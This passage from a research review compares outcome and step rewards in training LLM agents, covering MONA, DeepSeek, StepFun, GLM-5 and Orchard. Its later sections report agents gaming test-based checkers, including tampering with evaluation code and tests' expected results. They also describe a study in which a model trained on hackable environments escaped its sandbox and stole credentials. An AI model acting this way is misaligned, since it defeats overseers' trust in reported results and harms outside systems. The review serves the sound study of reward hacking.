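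The restriction that makes MONA safer also makes agents less capable, because they won't learn good strategies that their overseer fails to recognise. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against Lee Sedol that experts at first took for a mistake and later considered brilliant. If human players had had to approve each move in AlphaGo's training, it might never have learned to play like that. Farquhar and colleagues consider this loss of capability too great for the systems of early 2025, whose potential for harm they thought limited, and propose MONA for much more capable ones.

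### What each remedy relies on

| Remedy | What has to be right | Error that remains |
|---|---|---|
| VeriGate | The outcome checker, plus the step evaluator when every attempt fails | Exploitable step scores on the hardest tasks |
| RSPO | The outcome checker | Replayed attempts that succeeded through a loophole |
| ReNorm | The outcome checker | Undeserved credit for steps in successful attempts |
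| GRM and ADOPS | The outcome checker | Misleading scores that slow learning |
| PRIME | The outcome checker and a recently updated evaluator | Wrong division of credit between steps |
| RLVP | Exact rules and the outcome checker | Bad actions that no rule covers |
| MONA | The overseer | Single actions that wrongly gain approval |

An agent can pass many of the airline tasks in τ-bench by doing nothing, which shows how much depends on the outcome checker. VeriGate, RSPO, ReNorm and the shaping methods would treat such attempts as successes, and PRIME would train its evaluator to predict those successes. RLVP is especially vulnerable because it relies on the outcome reward to discourage inaction, which here breaks no rules and often earns full reward. A MONA overseer who knew the airline's policy could withhold approval when the agent should have acted, but would have to recognise this from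 the conversation alone.

For most software tasks, good hidden tests are probably easier to get than an overseer with reliable foresight, which favours methods that rely on the outcome checker. The case for those methods weakens when an agent can influence how its results are measured. Some methods can be combined. For example, a developer could add RLVP's penalties to VeriGate. But PRIME's step scores can't serve as MONA's approval, because they come from outcomes, which MONA must not use to reward earlier steps.

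## What developers of large models report

Companies such as DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba train much larger models than those in most of the experiments so far, and they publish technical reports that describe their rewards. A report shows which rewards a developer chose for an expensive training run, but it rarely includes a second run that differs only in the reward. The data, the architecture and the training algorithm usually change too. Developers can also leave out failed runs and trade secrets, so they may have tried step rewards even if their reports don't mention them.

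### Why DeepSeek dropped step evaluators

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes a failed attempt to use a process reward model (PRM) and gives three reasons for abandoning it. First, a step is hard to define in general reasoning. Second, it is hard to judge whether a step is correct, because automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, the researchers write that a learned PRM inevitably leads to reward hacking, and that retraining it takes extra computation and complicates the whole training process. DeepSeek's researchers trained R1-Zero, an earlier version of the model, with GRPO, rewarding only correct final answers and the required format. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

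They found PRMs good at ranking finished answers and guiding search, but concluded that the benefits in large-scale reinforcement learning were limited compared with the extra computation. They caution that their failure doesn't mean the approach can't work. They give no accuracy figures for the attempt and don't describe how they combined the step scores, which matters because Cheng and colleagues turned a collapse into an improvement just by replacing the sum of the scores with the minimum.

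The first objection is weaker for agents, whose steps normally end when the environment responds. The second still applies, since even the best models make errors on AgentProcessBench. The third also applies to learned models that score outcomes. DeepSeek's researchers avoided all learned reward models for reasoning tasks because they had seen such models exploited. For general questions without a checkable answer, they used a learned model of human preferences, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 training steps, because longer use risked reward hacking. Their experience is therefore stronger evidence for preferring exact checks to learned evaluators than for preferring outcome rewards to step rewards.

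Training for the final R1 model included a simple process reward, the share of words in its reasoning that were in the target language. This reward made the reasoning easier to read but slightly lowered performance, which the researchers accepted.

R1-Zero's gains were also uneven. DeepSeek-V3, a conventional chat model built on the same base, scored 39.2% on the AIME, about half of R1-Zero's score. But on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, R1-Zero resolved 43.2% and V3 42.0%. On Aider-Polyglot, a code-editing test, R1-Zero scored 12.2% and V3 49.6%. R1-Zero skipped the supervised training that V3 received, so the outcome reward may not be the cause of the uneven results.

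### Grading whole proofs

Ten months after R1, DeepSeek was again training on scores from a learned model. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) wanted to reward sound reasoning as well as right answers, and they noted that many proof problems have no final answer to check. They trained a verifier to read a complete proof, list its flaws and score it 1 if it was rigorous, 0.5 if it had minor errors or omissions, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed.

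Experts supplied the first proof scores, but a verifier rewarded only for matching them can score a bad proof correctly while listing flaws that don't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Adding its assessment to the verifier's reward raised the average quality of the verifier's analyses from 0.85 to 0.96 without making its scores less accurate. The meta-verifier itself measured that improvement, so the result is weaker evidence than a blind check by experts would be.

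The model that writes proofs must also assess its own work. Leaving out a format check, its reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × (1 − |self-assigned score − proof score|) × quality of the self-assessment

The verifier supplies the proof score. If a proof is worthless, the model earns 0.24 for rating it as worthless and explaining the flaws well, but 0 for rating it as perfect. A correct proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. The model can't score well by rating every proof as worthless, but it always earns more by accurately rating a proof it can't fix.

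This approach again judges the process, but it gives one reward for the whole response instead of a reward for each step. The verifier examines the reasoning line by line, and in a proof that reasoning is also the final output. The closest equivalent for an agent would be a checker that reads the entire trajectory before giving one score.

The design avoids R1's first objection because nobody has to divide a proof into steps. It also reduces the labelling problem, because the verifier examines each new proof many times and the meta-verifier checks any flaws it finds. These automatic labels completely replaced human ones in the last two rounds of training. To counter reward hacking, Shao and colleagues accept the extra work of repeatedly retraining the verifier on the model's latest proofs. The proof writer and the verifier may still miss the same errors, because the proof writer starts each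 round as a copy of the verifier.

The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition. Human experts, not the verifier, graded these proofs. The results depended on an extensive search that started with 64 proofs per problem and 64 analyses of each, then refined the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Shao and colleagues didn't train a comparable model on final answers alone, so it is unclear how much the proof-based reward contributed.

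### Rewards in the agent models of 2026

StepFun's *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) and Zhipu's *GLM-5* (2026) both describe agent training based mainly on the result of a whole attempt. StepFun uses rules to check code and a language model to check science answers. Another model grades search agents on whether they found the right entities. For research reports, a judge marks each rubric item as satisfied, partially satisfied or unsatisfied. StepFun converts these marks to pass or fail because the "partially satisfied" marks often differed from experts' judgements. The evaluators in AgentProcessBench had similar difficulty with neutral steps.

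StepFun's outcome rewards still produce different advantages within an attempt. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward from each point, and the advantage at that point is the actual reward minus the prediction. If an attempt succeeds and earns a reward of 1, a choice made when the critic predicted 0.3 has an advantage of +0.7, and one made when it predicted 0.9 has an advantage of +0.1. The critic resembles a step evaluator, but its errors do less harm. It only sets the baseline, so a bad prediction makes learning noisier but doesn't change, on average, which choices training favours.

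The one exception is an attempt that runs out of space before it finishes. StepFun then uses the critic's prediction as the reward, so that the model isn't penalised as if it had failed. Training stayed stable even with 20% of attempts cut off. In these cases an error by the critic changes the reward, and a policy could in principle gain reward by running out of space in situations the critic overrates.

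StepFun also reports a small experiment in checking the evaluator's reasoning. It trains a reward model to compare two answers to an open-ended task, and an additional verifier lowers the reward model's own reward when that model prefers the right answer for bad reasons. Over 200 steps of reinforcement learning on an internal model, this improved every benchmark by 0.5% to 3%. The method resembles DeepSeek's meta-verifier, which also checks the evaluator's reasoning rather than an agent's individual actions.

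Zhipu trains GLM-5's coding agents on more than 10,000 software and terminal tasks with automatic checks. Each attempt gets one reward, from which the algorithm subtracts the group's mean. Zhipu's researchers exclude attempts that failed because the environment crashed, so that the model isn't penalised for failures it did not cause. If more than half of a group's attempts remain, they replace the excluded ones with copies of valid attempts. Otherwise, they discard the group.

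GLM-5's last training stage, which restores skills lost during earlier stages, does use a denser signal. Checkpoints from those earlier stages act as teachers. Each token's advantage is the log-ratio of its probability under the teacher to its probability under the current model, similar to the log-ratio Oh and colleagues use for actions. This gives feedback on every token without a separate step evaluator, but it can only transfer what the teachers already learned.

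Developers may prefer outcome rewards partly because they require fewer judgments. In the training data for Orchard, an open system for training agents, coding trajectories average 47.5 turns. For a batch of 128 trajectories of that length, a judge that scores each turn would make about 6,080 judgments per update, compared with 128 for a judge that scores only whole trajectories.

### A score for how well an agent checks its work

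In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) add a process score, but only one per trajectory. They argue that hidden tests can't distinguish a robust fix from a lucky one. Their judge model reads the whole trajectory and scores it on seven criteria. One concerns the fix itself and has a weight of 0.15. The other six concern how the agent verified its work, such as whether it wrote a test that reproduces the problem and how it responded when a check failed. The judge penalises the agent for ignoring an error, but not for encountering one, because errors are normal during exploration.

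The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified issues that a model with 35 billion parameters resolved, averaged over three evaluation runs. The outcome reward depends on whether the hidden tests pass. In balanced sampling, the agent makes extra attempts at a task to get a mix of successes and failures. The teacher signal rewards the model for matching a larger model token by token.

| Training | Issues resolved |
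|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 61.4% |
| Teacher signal alone | 66.1% |
| Outcome reward with balanced sampling | 69.1% |
| Outcome reward and teacher signal | 69.3% |
| Verification score added | 69.7% |
| Same agent, best of six attempts chosen by a value model | 73.0% |

The verification score's lead over outcome rewards is 0.6 points, or three issues out of 500, which chance could easily produce. The outcome reward accounts for 7.7 of the 8.3 points gained before the value model is used. The judge's input also includes the correct patch and the names of the official tests, so even a larger gain could have come partly from that information.

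Peng and colleagues say the score improves both success and self-verification. Their evidence for better self-verification is that the judge's average score rose to 0.76 during training, but that score would be expected to rise because the judge supplies the reward. The success rate also rose, which is more reassuring, since it did not rise in the runs where a policy exploited its evaluator. A better test of self-verification would be to have people assess the checks written by agents trained with and without the score.

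Orchard's clearest comparison of step-level information is in imitation learning. A teacher model reads each failed attempt and estimates how the chance of success changed from step to step. The agent then learns to imitate only the stretches where the estimate rose. Adding about 32,000 failed attempts raised success from 59.3% to 61.2%. This also doubled the number of trajectories, so the larger quantity of data may explain some of the gain.

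Another Orchard experiment suggests that how well outcome training generalises depends on how much training the agent has already had. Peng and colleagues applied it to a lightly trained agent and a heavily trained one. The lightly trained agent improved by 2.0 points on SWE-bench Verified and by 6.7 points, from 22.0% to 28.7%, on a version covering other programming languages. The heavily trained agent improved by 3.2 points on SWE-bench Verified but got slightly worse on the version covering other languages. The lightly trained agent still did much worse overall, so this isn't a reason to skip the earlier training. But a comparison of step and outcome rewards from one starting model may not hold for another.

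### When agents game the outcome checker

*The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, gives unusually detailed figures on cheating in software tasks. The team removed later commits from the repositories and disabled internet access where tasks didn't need it, then reviewed a model's attempts at training tasks for behaviour that could lead to an undeserved pass. The model passed the tests in 60.0% of attempts.

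| Behaviour | Share of attempts | Tests passed |
|---|---|---|
| Fitting the solution to visible tests | 30.0% | 51.6% |
| Searching the repository's history | 21.1% | 56.6% |
| Tailoring the patch to the evaluator | 8.8% | 56.4% |
| Tampering with the evaluation code | 8.3% | 41.5% |
| Looking up a fix elsewhere | 7.0% | 61.7% |
| Retrieving a ready-made solution | 4.3% | 72.3% |
| Tampering with the tests' expected results | 3.7% | 47.3% |

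These rates measure suspicious behaviour, which isn't proven cheating. Low pass rates for such attempts don't mean that training would discourage the behaviour. In an invented example, honest attempts pass on 80% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones, and an agent tampers only on hard tasks, which raises its pass rate there to 40%. Tampering would have a below-average pass rate, but GRPO would still reinforce it because it compares attempts at the same task.

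The Qwen team responded by filtering out bad tasks and monitoring how agents reached their results. Across three versions of SWE-bench, the rate of issues resolved by cheating fell from 28.57% to 0.56%, while the rate resolved cleanly rose from 40.22% to 60.53%. If these rates are shares of the same tasks, the total fell from 68.8% to 61.1%, so anyone comparing only totals would have chosen the agent that cheated more. Preventing the cheating required information about the agents' process, even though the reward was still based on tests.

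With test-based rewards, an honest agent can also go unrewarded because the task or its tests are defective. Some tasks in the Qwen team's data had instructions that depended on private discussions, or tests that required a typing error in the output. Such defects were much more common among tasks that a model never solved. Methods such as VeriGate use step scores only when every attempt fails, so on software tasks they would apply those scores disproportionately to defective tasks. Filtering the tasks first would help, though the team's judge was less reliable at checking whether tests matched the instructions (F1 of 81.2) than whether the instructions were clear (90.8).

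In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Anthropic researchers Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) deliberately trained a large model on 80 production environments that they knew to be hackable. The model learned to cheat in training. In simulated cybersecurity tests, it also broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked outside infrastructure to get an answer key. In one test it did so even after describing the target as real. The model they started from never made such attacks.

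The model's pursuit of a high score generalised, undesirably, to situations it had not trained on. It appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, so ordinary safety tests could easily have missed the problem. Qi and colleagues deliberately chose hackable environments and give no rate of cheating, so the experiment doesn't show how often normal training would produce such a model. It also doesn't show whether an agent that learned to exploit a step evaluator would behave the same way.
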